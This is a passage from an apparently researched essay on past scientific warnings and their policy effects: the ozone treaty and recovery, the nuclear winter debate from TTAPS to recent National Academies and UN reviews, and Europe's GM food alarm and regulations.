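Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, with a ten-year delay for developing countries. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and required experts to review the science at least every four years. Revisions in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the 50 percent cut into an almost complete phase-out, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996.

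### What the scare of the 1970s left behind

British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, so Farman's group did not owe its discovery to the spray-can scare. But the group could suggest a cause immediately because Molina and Rowland had already proposed one. The scientists who went to Antarctica in 1986 and 1987 to test that explanation also depended on work from the 1970s. Congress had told NASA in 1975 to study the upper atmosphere, and this programme had trained researchers and paid for instruments that could detect small amounts of reactive chlorine.

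In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used that clause to sue the agency in 1984, when estimates of ozone loss were at their lowest. The settlement gave the EPA until 1987 to decide whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers then had a reason to support a treaty, because they faced possible controls that would not apply to their European competitors.

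EBSCO, a reference publisher, credits the 1978 ban with making other countries more willing to discuss ozone. The ban was less helpful in the negotiations, because American companies felt they had already made their sacrifice and Europe had not. Some European officials suspected that the Americans wanted a treaty because DuPont had substitutes ready to sell.

The falling estimates may have reduced trust in scientists, and they certainly delayed action. Opponents of regulation cited every lower figure, and a cap on production in 1980 would have kept a good deal of chlorine out of the atmosphere. By several accounts, American chemistry departments also largely stopped inviting Rowland to lecture for about a decade.

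The damage to policy credibility seems to have been limited. NASA kept funding ozone research throughout the quiet years, and governments turned to many of the same scientists when they resumed serious negotiations. Molina and Rowland shared the Tyler Prize, a major environmental award, in 1983. The Academy's decision to publish ranges probably helped. The 1984 estimate of 2 to 4 percent was at the bottom of the 1976 range, so the later report did not contradict the earlier one. Someone who remembered only the projection of 30 to 50 percent had more reason to feel misled, although that figure assumed rapid growth in production that never happened.

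We can't tell how long this goodwill would have lasted without the ozone hole. The scientists recovered their influence because a measurement proved them right and anyone could see the result on a map.

### Why governments agreed

The people involved have given different explanations for why governments acted. In Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, Robert Watson, who ran NASA's ozone research in the 1980s, credits powerful new science. Susan Solomon, who led an American expedition to study the ozone hole in 1986, told the same magazine that people understood the link to skin cancer. Rowland thought governments had needed a crisis, and he told Ochert (1999), in *A warm weather warning*, that he feared they would wait for another before acting again.

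The sociologist Sheldon Ungar developed the popular version of the argument in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). He assumed that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. He argued that they came to understand ozone because it fitted "bridging metaphors", images from popular culture that connect a technical subject to something familiar. *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes a passage in which Ungar identifies the main metaphor as rays penetrating a protective shield through a hole. People who had watched *Star Trek* already knew the danger of a failed shield. The hole also created what he called a hot crisis, an immediate and concrete risk that affected everyday life, whereas climate change had neither a familiar metaphor nor that immediacy.

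An episode from May 1987 helps show why people cared about ozone loss. Newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun cream to a treaty. The ridicule that followed weakened the treaty's opponents inside the administration, and in June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement. A proposal about reaction rates would probably not have provoked the same response.

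Ungar's argument explains less about the treaty. The American public had already turned against spray cans in 1974, before there was a hole, and Britain signed in 1987 although its public was not yet very concerned. Moseman, in *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't*, describes the discovery as a "bolt from the blue" that spurred the international response. *The ozone story* goes further and says that only the hole and irrefutable evidence ended the stalemate between scientists and industry. But governments signed before anyone had established the cause of the hole. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into it announced the decisive results, which showed ozone falling where reactive chlorine rose. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because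 scientists could not yet explain it. The hole surely made delegates more anxious to reach a deal, but it explains the full phase-out agreed in 1990 better than the treaty's 50 percent cut.

Other writers emphasise money, arguing that governments could act because substitutes were cheap and DuPont expected to profit from them. This fits the 1978 spray-can ban well but the 1987 Protocol poorly, because manufacturers had no commercial replacement ready for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont said in 1986 that it could probably develop substitutes in about five years, but only if regulation created a market for more expensive products. That September it endorsed international limits on CFCs, which made up only about 2 percent of its revenue.

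DuPont still resisted a phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes then arrived faster than most people had expected. Some electronics companies replaced CFC solvents with one made partly from orange peel, and others found that they didn't need to clean their circuit boards. It appears that the prospect of regulation produced most of the substitutes, which made stricter regulation possible.

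Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more credit to expert assessment. In the early 1980s several national and international bodies published separate reports, and each side quoted the one that suited it. NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others then produced a joint assessment, published in 1986, with about 150 scientists from several countries. It established that all the models projected large ozone losses if CFC emissions kept growing, though some disagreements between the models remained. Opponents of regulation could no longer defend unlimited growth by pointing to uncertainty. After 1987, technical panels that included industry engineers assessed substitutes and told governments which uses of the chemicals they could eliminate and how soon.

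The sociologist Reiner Grundmann argues in *Transnational Environmental Policy* (2001) that governments acted while important scientific questions were still open, because a network of outspoken scientists, officials and campaigners persuaded them. Grundmann thinks Rowland mattered because he was willing to call publicly for a ban when many colleagues thought it improper. Grundmann is right that the science was incomplete in 1987, but his argument is compatible with much of Parson's, since negotiators only needed to agree on the narrower point that CFC growth was dangerous.

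The factor Parson identifies, combined with the threat of American regulation, best fits the timing of the 1987 treaty. Neither would have existed in the same form without the institutions and laws that followed the spray-can scare.

### Recovery so far

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites these dates and is published by the World Meteorological Organization, which co-sponsors the assessments. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, and its executive summary is already out, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

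The ozone hole varies a lot from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because of an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA says that recovery is still on track for later this century and that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine were still at their 2000 levels.

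The treaty's institutions are also still at work. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on a $695 million package to help developing countries comply from 2027 to 2029. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says governments have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The main remaining gap is in feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The Protocol exempts them on the assumption that little escapes, but Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, according to research, feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Governments had discussed controlled substances used as feedstocks a year before the Kigali meeting but postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

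## Nuclear winter: a televised warning and its revision

Nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might cause. Measurements in Antarctica vindicated the ozone scientists, but only a nuclear war could vindicate the scientists who warned of nuclear winter. Most Americans first heard of nuclear winter in the autumn of 1983, as a possible cause of human extinction. Within three years, prominent climate scientists had published much milder estimates.

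### How burning cities could cool the planet

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. Burning buildings, plastics and oil give off soot, which absorbs sunlight. If the fires merge into a firestorm, with winds blowing inward from every side, a column of hot air can carry the soot 10 kilometres up or more. Sunlight then heats the soot and the air around it, so both rise further. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. The ground beneath it cools and rainfall decreases. Crops are the main concern, because they fail at temperatures that people easily survive.

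The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from a nuclear war in 1982, but did not calculate how much it would cool the ground. Five American scientists did so the following year in *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), usually called TTAPS after their initials. One of them was Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*, who had studied how a 1971 dust storm cooled the surface of Mars.

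*Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile but detailed article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains how TTAPS calculated the amount of smoke. TTAPS multiplied the area that explosions would ignite by the amount of fuel on it, the share that would burn and the share that would turn into smoke. The main scenario was a war of 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. It produced 225 million tons of smoke, and average land temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell to −23°C after three weeks and stayed below freezing for about three months. Across many scenarios of several thousand megatons, TTAPS found that daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

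In the TTAPS model, a war of only 100 megatons caused almost as much cooling as the main scenario. It involved 1,000 explosions over cities, compared with about 2,000 in the larger war, and TTAPS assumed that each area hit held twice as much fuel. The cooling therefore depended far more on how much of the cities burned than on the total explosive power.

Errors in the estimated amount of smoke greatly affect such results, because the light that gets through falls exponentially as smoke increases. If a layer of smoke lets through 2 percent of sunlight, half as much smoke would let through about 14 percent, and a tenth as much about two-thirds. Some weapons experts quoted by Reason thought TTAPS had overestimated the smoke by a factor of ten.

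The model was also one-dimensional, meaning it calculated conditions at different heights but not in different places. It had no winds or seasons, and no oceans to warm the land. It spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start, although gaps in a real cloud would let in more light. The paper called its results "necessarily imprecise".

### Publicity before the paper

By the time *Science* published TTAPS on 23 December 1983, millions of people already knew its conclusion. According to Reason, the organisers of a conference on nuclear winter had hired a public relations firm in April, for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000. On 30 October Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. *Parade* asked on its cover whether nuclear war would be the end of the world, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When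 Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The conference opened in Washington on 31 October. On 20 November about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan discussed nuclear winter in the studio debate that followed.

In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) gave a land temperature of −25°C, said that even a 100-megaton war could devastate the climate, and saw "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He admitted that he and his colleagues might have missed something that would make the effects milder, but immediately added that further harmful effects were likely. TTAPS dealt with physics and did not predict extinction. In a companion paper on biology, Sagan and his co-authors said more cautiously that nobody could rule out extinction.

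Critics later complained that the publicity came before peer review. The complaint is only partly fair. Sagan told *Parade* readers that more than 100 scientists had already examined the results, and many of them had done so at a closed meeting in April 1983. Other scientists, however, had to wait almost eight weeks after the article to read the full paper. The organisers' timing is harder to defend, because they hired the public relations firm in the same month as the closed meeting and so seem to have planned a campaign before they could know whether the findings would hold up.

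The historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote the standard account, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), argues that Sagan went to the public because the Reagan administration was hostile to the policy his findings seemed to require. Sagan's fame also helped get the paper published. Three of its authors worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared angering the administration, and Smithsonian magazine reports that Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

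In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He put the threshold for nuclear winter at 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them. Accepting the science therefore seemed to mean accepting near-disarmament, so supporters of a large arsenal had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the science.

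### Milder estimates and attacks on the science

Researchers replaced the early single-column model of the atmosphere with three-dimensional models that included winds, seasons and the heat of the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, summarised the new results in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, and concluded that the original apocalyptic predictions had become extremely unlikely. Their models showed the northern continents cooling by roughly 10 to 15°C in summer and by less in winter, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

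That would still be enough to ruin harvests across much of the northern hemisphere. An international study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries concluded in 1985 that the indirect effects of a large war, especially famine, could kill more people than the explosions. In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, Malone said he thought this study had settled the scientific question. The revision therefore greatly weakened the argument that nuclear war could cause extinction, but had much less effect on the argument that it could cause mass starvation.

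The sharpest criticism from a scientist came from Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Emanuel (1986) wrote in *Nuclear winter*, a January commentary in *Nature*, that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He objected that researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, that their climate models were very approximate, and that results had appeared in the popular press before peer review. The commentary introduced a paper that modelled smoke in its first hours and found that it could rise fast enough to form clouds. Rain might then remove much of the smoke before it spread across a continent.

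Emanuel was right about the uncertainties, but his complaint about peer review was out of date by 1986. *Scientists on nuclear winter*, a March 1986 letter in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that the international study had gone through extensive review at a 1985 workshop that included scientists from American nuclear weapons laboratories.

Political opponents found the revision useful. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in The Wall Street Journal in November 1986, Seitz wrote that the theory had been laid to rest alongside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist who supported arms control, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. A critical blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), quotes the remark. Rathjens's objection is more telling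 than Seitz's because he had no political reason to want the theory to fail.

The warning also met organised opposition. In 1984 a small group of physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute to support President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, cited in Smithsonian magazine, argue that supporters of the plan attacked first Sagan and then science in general. The institute later used similar tactics against climate science.

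### The Kuwait oil fires

In 1991 Sagan made a prediction that anyone could check within a year. During the Gulf War, Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait set fire to more than 600 of its oil wells. On 22 January, when the first wells were burning, Sagan told the television programme *Nightline* that he and his colleagues expected effects "very similar" to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano. That eruption led to a "year without a summer" in Europe and North America. Discover (1992) quoted him as saying that serious crop failures seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia.

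Eight days later he repeated the warning in the Los Angeles Times (1991), predicting spring and summer frosts and noting that one freezing night can destroy the Asian rice crop. He conceded that the smoke would not rise as high as Tambora's cloud, but calculated that a massive oil fire would let through about as much sunlight as that cloud had.

The fires burned until November. They turned day into night in parts of the Gulf and lowered temperatures there by several degrees. But most of the smoke stayed in the lower few kilometres of the atmosphere, where rain and wind cleared it within weeks, and it had no noticeable effect on the climate elsewhere. The *Dallas Morning News* article *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) said Sagan had been "burned" by the fires, as had King Hussein of Jordan, who had predicted they would speed up global warming. Sagan later admitted the mistake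 in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

The fires were a poor test of nuclear winter because they burned at hundreds of separate points in a desert, whereas the theory concerns dense cities burning all at once and producing enough heat to drive soot upwards. They do count against the idea that smoke released at low altitude will lift itself into the stratosphere. Smoke that starts higher can rise as the sun heats it, and in 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose this way from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months.

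The Kuwait oil fires were a much fairer test of Sagan's judgement. According to the Dallas Morning News, his article had said that the fires could demonstrate the nuclear winter theory, so people could reasonably draw conclusions from the result. In terms of cry-wolf research, his warning about the fires was a clear false alarm, while the 1983 warning remains untested.

### Did the warning change policy?

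Officials took up the subject quickly. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from a defence laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, lists several congressional hearings in 1984 and 1985. Congress also required the Pentagon to report on nuclear winter in 1985, asked it to redo the report in 1986, and required the government to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency funded research. Some of this would probably have happened without Sagan's campaign, since a House subcommittee had already held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's work in September 1982.

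Decisions that nuclear winter changed are much harder to find. The Pentagon concluded in its 1985 report that the findings only strengthened the existing policy of preventing nuclear war through deterrence. Reagan used nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he had announced seven months before the *Parade* article. Soviet officials used it to argue that even a limited nuclear war would be devastating. Leon Goure, an American political scientist, told Congress he saw no public sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. Badash also describes people who accepted that nuclear winter might happen but regarded it as one more horror among many.

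John Kingdon's account of policy windows helps explain this. Officials had a problem to address, but the main proposal was a huge cut in nuclear weapons that neither superpower could safely make alone. Some proposed avoiding cities or using smaller weapons, but Scouras and colleagues report that officials thought existing plans already limited unwanted damage, or were unsure how such changes would affect deterrence.

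The best evidence of the warning's influence comes from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In February 1985, Reagan told The New York Times that "a great many reputable scientists" thought a nuclear war could have no winner, and mentioned both nuclear winter and the year without a summer. According to Smithsonian magazine, Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said the Soviet and American models had been a great stimulus to act.

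Reagan's remark carries some weight because he made it at the time, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and used the subject to defend a programme he already wanted. Gorbachev's comment in 1988 was partly diplomatic courtesy. By 2000 he was looking back on his own record and had good reason to describe arms reduction as a moral choice rather than something a failing economy had forced on him. The 1986 Chernobyl accident had also shown Soviet leaders what radiation could do.

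Sergei Tretyakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States, claimed that the KGB had invented the theory of nuclear winter to frighten the West. This is very unlikely, because the American scientists did their own calculations and explained where their ideas came from. Soviet propaganda certainly used the theory, however.

Some nuclear winter scientists say their work helped end the Cold War. Scouras and colleagues call this claim "particularly speculative" and conclude that the debate had "essentially no policy impact". Their conclusion may be slightly too strong, since both leaders evidently knew about the theory and may have taken it seriously. But there is no good evidence that either would have negotiated differently without it.

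### Why interest disappeared, and how research resumed

Scouras and colleagues counted the main scientific and policy publications on nuclear winter. The number peaked soon after TTAPS, then fell to one or two a year from 1987 and to almost none between 1994 and 2006. They attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science with politics, and uncertainties that scientists could not resolve.

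The first decline came at least two years before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War can't have caused it. The milder estimates and the attacks on the field may have discouraged researchers, but relations between the superpowers were also improving, and the large assessments had already been published. The end of the Cold War is a much better explanation for the silence after 1993, because interest in nuclear weapons as a whole collapsed, including in subjects unrelated to Sagan.

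Research resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock, Brian Toon (a TTAPS author) and their colleagues applied modern climate models to a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed 100 explosions the size of the Hiroshima bomb, mostly over cities. In the simulation, the smoke cooled the world by an average of 1.25°C for several years and reduced rain and snow by 10 percent. They also simulated a large war between the United States and Russia, which cooled the world by 7 to 8°C and still left it 4°C colder after ten years. The cold was less extreme than in TTAPS but lasted much longer, because the new models lifted soot higher than most earlier ones.

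Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues used such results in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* to estimate how many people would have nothing to eat two years after a war if countries stopped trading food. The smallest war they modelled between India and Pakistan would leave about 255 million people without food, the largest about 2.5 billion, and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Governments might keep trading and farmers might switch to hardier crops, so these figures are not forecasts. They also imply that billions would survive even the largest war considered.

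Scientists still disagree about how high the smoke from a nuclear war would rise and how long the cooling would last. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with the same climate model that Robock's colleagues had used. It found no nuclear winter, because most of the smoke stayed too low to cause one. Robock and Toon replied that the group had modelled a fire with too little fuel to represent a dense city. A second weapons laboratory, Livermore, then found that smoke would rise higher than Los Alamos had estimated, but that the cooling would end sooner than Robock's colleagues had predicted. Much as in the 1980s, the dispute is about how much fuel a city contains and whether it would burn as a firestorm.

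Government interest returned more slowly than the research. According to Scouras and colleagues, the first new studies drew on National Science Foundation grants made for other purposes. Later money came from a Swiss government task force, a Swedish physicians' group and Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. The US Department of Energy paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies, but as of 2024 Congress had held no hearings on the new work. By then India and Pakistan had enlarged their arsenals, North Korea had tested nuclear weapons, and Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine, so the end of the Cold War cannot explain why officials remained uninterested.

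The dispute of the 1980s probably explains part of the gap in research. Scouras and colleagues found that charges of political bias gave officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the science. People were still making these charges decades later. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, for example, contrasts Robock's single-digit cooling with the −25°C of 1983 as a reason to distrust him. The end of the Cold War therefore seems likely to have caused most of the gap, and the dispute likely made it easier for officials to leave the subject alone once nuclear danger returned. Neither effect can be measured, and some officials would have avoided a theory with such inconvenient implications however carefully Sagan had presented it.

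### The new official studies

Congress finally ordered a new review in the defence bill for 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) neither confirmed nor rejected nuclear winter. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how cold the world would become. It proposed four scenarios for future research, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and noted that many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals allow. Uncertainty was especially large about fires and how people and economies would respond. The committee's main recommendation was that government agencies organise systematic comparisons between models, as climate scientists have done for decades.

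This is a modest result after more than 40 years, and Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that it leaves scientists divided. But the committee treated the subject as a legitimate scientific question that deserves public money, which is a partial recovery of its credibility.

In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly began a broader study by creating an independent panel to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war, including effects on climate and farming. France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it. The panel will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It has 21 members, and its deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a physician who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. At the launch he said he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing scientifically "that a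 nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. Governments that dislike the panel's report will be able to quote this claim, because he made it before the panel had done its work and it goes well beyond the famine estimates of 2022.

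## Genetically modified food: the European alarm of the late 1990s and the rules it left

The European alarm about genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s led to some of the strictest food laws in the world, whereas the warning about nuclear winter led to hearings and studies but few decisions. Nobody has shown, however, that the GM food on sale harmed anyone's health. A GM crop contains genes that scientists have added or changed in the laboratory. The most common GM crops survive a weedkiller, so that farmers can spray the whole field, or make a protein that kills insects.

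### The scientists' own alarm

Scientists worried about the technique behind genetically modified food long before shoppers did. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine genes from a gut bacterium with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could escape and give people cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and several colleagues asked researchers worldwide to halt certain experiments, and the researchers complied.

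In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume experiments they had halted. They had little data on the risks, and those experiments could have supplied some. One evening lawyers told them how courts might treat a laboratory accident, which made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight that let most work resume, with stricter containment rules for experiments thought to be more hazardous. Only four or five people voted against it.

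The first press reports were respectful, but years of conflict followed. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council eventually allowed the research with extra safeguards, on the advice of a panel of residents. Congress debated several bills. In March 1977 Berg told a television interviewer that speaking out had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would say if he had to choose again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

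The feared accidents did not happen. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. The preparedness paradox cannot explain the good safety record, because the record continued after the precautions ended. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) argue that scientists benefited from their openness, because Congress passed no restrictive law and officials accepted rules that could change as knowledge grew. Berg and Maxine Singer had both helped organise Asilomar, so they were judging their own work, but the outcome supports them. Scientists who had raised what turned out to be a false alarm kept the government's confidence, perhaps because they had restricted their own research and then helped revise the restrictions.

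Berg and Singer regretted that the debate had concentrated on the novelty of the technique and that government agencies went on applying special tests to whatever it produced. A plant with one known genetic change could face stricter rules than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. The organisers had also deliberately kept ethical and legal questions off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because practical uses seemed remote.

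### How Europe turned against GM food

Europeans first encountered GM food around the time of a much more serious food scandal. For years the British government had assured people that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 it announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake and had damaged public confidence in what governments said about risk.

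British shoppers accepted GM food at first. From February 1996 two supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, sold purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less for their size than ordinary purée, and customers bought about 1.8 million of them. Later that year GM soya from the American company Monsanto began to arrive mixed with ordinary soya. More than half of processed foods contained soya. The GM variety saved farmers work but offered no benefit to European shoppers, who could not tell which products contained it.

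In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that rats fed on GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. Pusztai had not published his results, and the institute suspended him within days. The story returned to the news in February 1999, when about twenty scientists publicly supported him. The *Daily Mirror* pictured Tony Blair, the prime minister, as Frankenstein's monster because he had said he was happy to eat GM food. Other papers wrote about "Frankenstein foods" or "Frankenfood", a word an American professor of English had coined in a letter to *The New York Times* in 1992.

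Supermarkets responded within weeks. The frozen food chain Iceland had already removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998. In March and April 1999, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and the British branches of Unilever and Nestlé promised to do the same. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, did not report until June. It found Pusztai's study flawed in design, execution and analysis, and said nobody should draw conclusions from it. *The Lancet* published part of the work in October, but by then the companies had made their decision. They had little reason to reverse it, because GM ingredients were not attracting any customers.

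### Stopped approvals and new laws

The European Union (EU) approved its last GM crop of the 1990s in 1998. In June 1999 five governments, led by France, said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes the result as a de facto moratorium, which ended in spring 2004 when the EU approved a few products and left about thirty waiting. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 it ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

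In March 2001 the EU replaced its main law on releasing GM organisms with Directive 2001/18. The directive required companies to assess long-term and indirect effects on the environment, monitor crops after approval and reapply within ten years. Two regulations in 2003 required a label on food if more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient came from GM sources, even for refined oil in which no test could find modified DNA. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did.

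Without the events of 1996 to 1999, Europe would probably still have had separate rules for GM crops, but with milder labelling requirements and no six-year gap in approvals. The EU had passed its first law specifically on GM organisms in 1990, when few people were paying attention. Drawing on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, Nisbet and Huge trace the difference between Europe and the United States to the early involvement of consumer groups, trade unions and environmentalists in European decisions.

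EU farmers now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, most of it in Spain. Yet the EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya a year, mostly GM and mostly for animal feed. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat this soya do not legally need a GM label.

### Why Americans worried less

American companies sold many of the same crops, and by 2000 more than half of processed food in the United States contained GM ingredients. Nisbet and Huge analysed the 767 articles on plant biotechnology they found in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. Coverage rose slightly in 1986 and 1987, fell below 20 articles a year for most of the 1990s, and peaked in 2000.

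Their explanation starts with the regulators. In 1986 the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation and feared that Congress might pass a special law, divided responsibility among three existing agencies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for food, the Environmental Protection Agency for crops that produce pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture for field trials. They were to judge each product regardless of how it was made. In 1992 the FDA decided that most GM foods needed neither approval before sale nor a special label. While reviewing a GM hormone that makes cows produce more milk, it also ruled that it could not consider social or economic effects.

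Such agencies hear mainly from scientists and companies, and give the most weight to technical arguments. Newspapers therefore assigned GM crops to science and business reporters, who wrote about rules and markets. A wider range of groups can take part in Congress, and political reporters have a conflict to cover there. Nisbet and Huge compare GM crops with research on stem cells from human embryos, which became a national political dispute in 2001.

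| | Plant biotechnology, 2000–2002 | Stem cell research, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the peak year | 155 | nearly 500 |
| Share written by political and general reporters | 12% | 25% |
| Share on opinion pages | 21% | 34% |
| Average emphasis on political conflict, from 0 to 2 | 0.47 | 1.02 |

American campaigners had a good opportunity to change this in September 2000, when a laboratory they had paid to test taco shells found StarLink in them. Regulators had approved this GM maize only for animals because its protein might cause allergies. Food companies recalled millions of packages. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed three senior executives of its crop division and put the division up for sale. But the disputed presidential election soon dominated the news, and the front pages of the two newspapers carried only eight articles on plant biotechnology all year. Government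 scientists later tested people who believed StarLink had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. Regulators stopped approving crops for animals alone but otherwise changed little.

The account is plausible, but Nisbet and Huge did not analyse European newspapers, so they could not test it against other explanations. For example, American officials had not recently lost public trust over beef, and American farmers were already earning money from GM crops. The influence could also run the other way, since an issue is easier to leave to agencies when few voters care about it.

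### Later evidence on safety

In 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. For *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies committee examined about 900 studies and found no convincing evidence that existing GM foods were less safe than others. It also compared rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten much less. The patterns did not suggest harm from GM food, though such comparisons could miss a small effect. Critics later argued that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest, but that does not explain why European research led to a similar conclusion.

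The best-known evidence on the other side came from Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist. In September 2012 he reported in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* that rats fed for two years on a GM maize, or given the weedkiller used with it, developed more tumours and died earlier. The paper included photographs of rats with very large tumours. Séralini had used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age, so chance could easily have produced the differences. He gave journalists early access to the paper only if they promised not to consult other scientists, which kept criticism out of the first reports. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, saying the results were inconclusive but not fraudulent. Another journal republished it in 2014, and later EU-funded feeding studies of the same maize found no harm.

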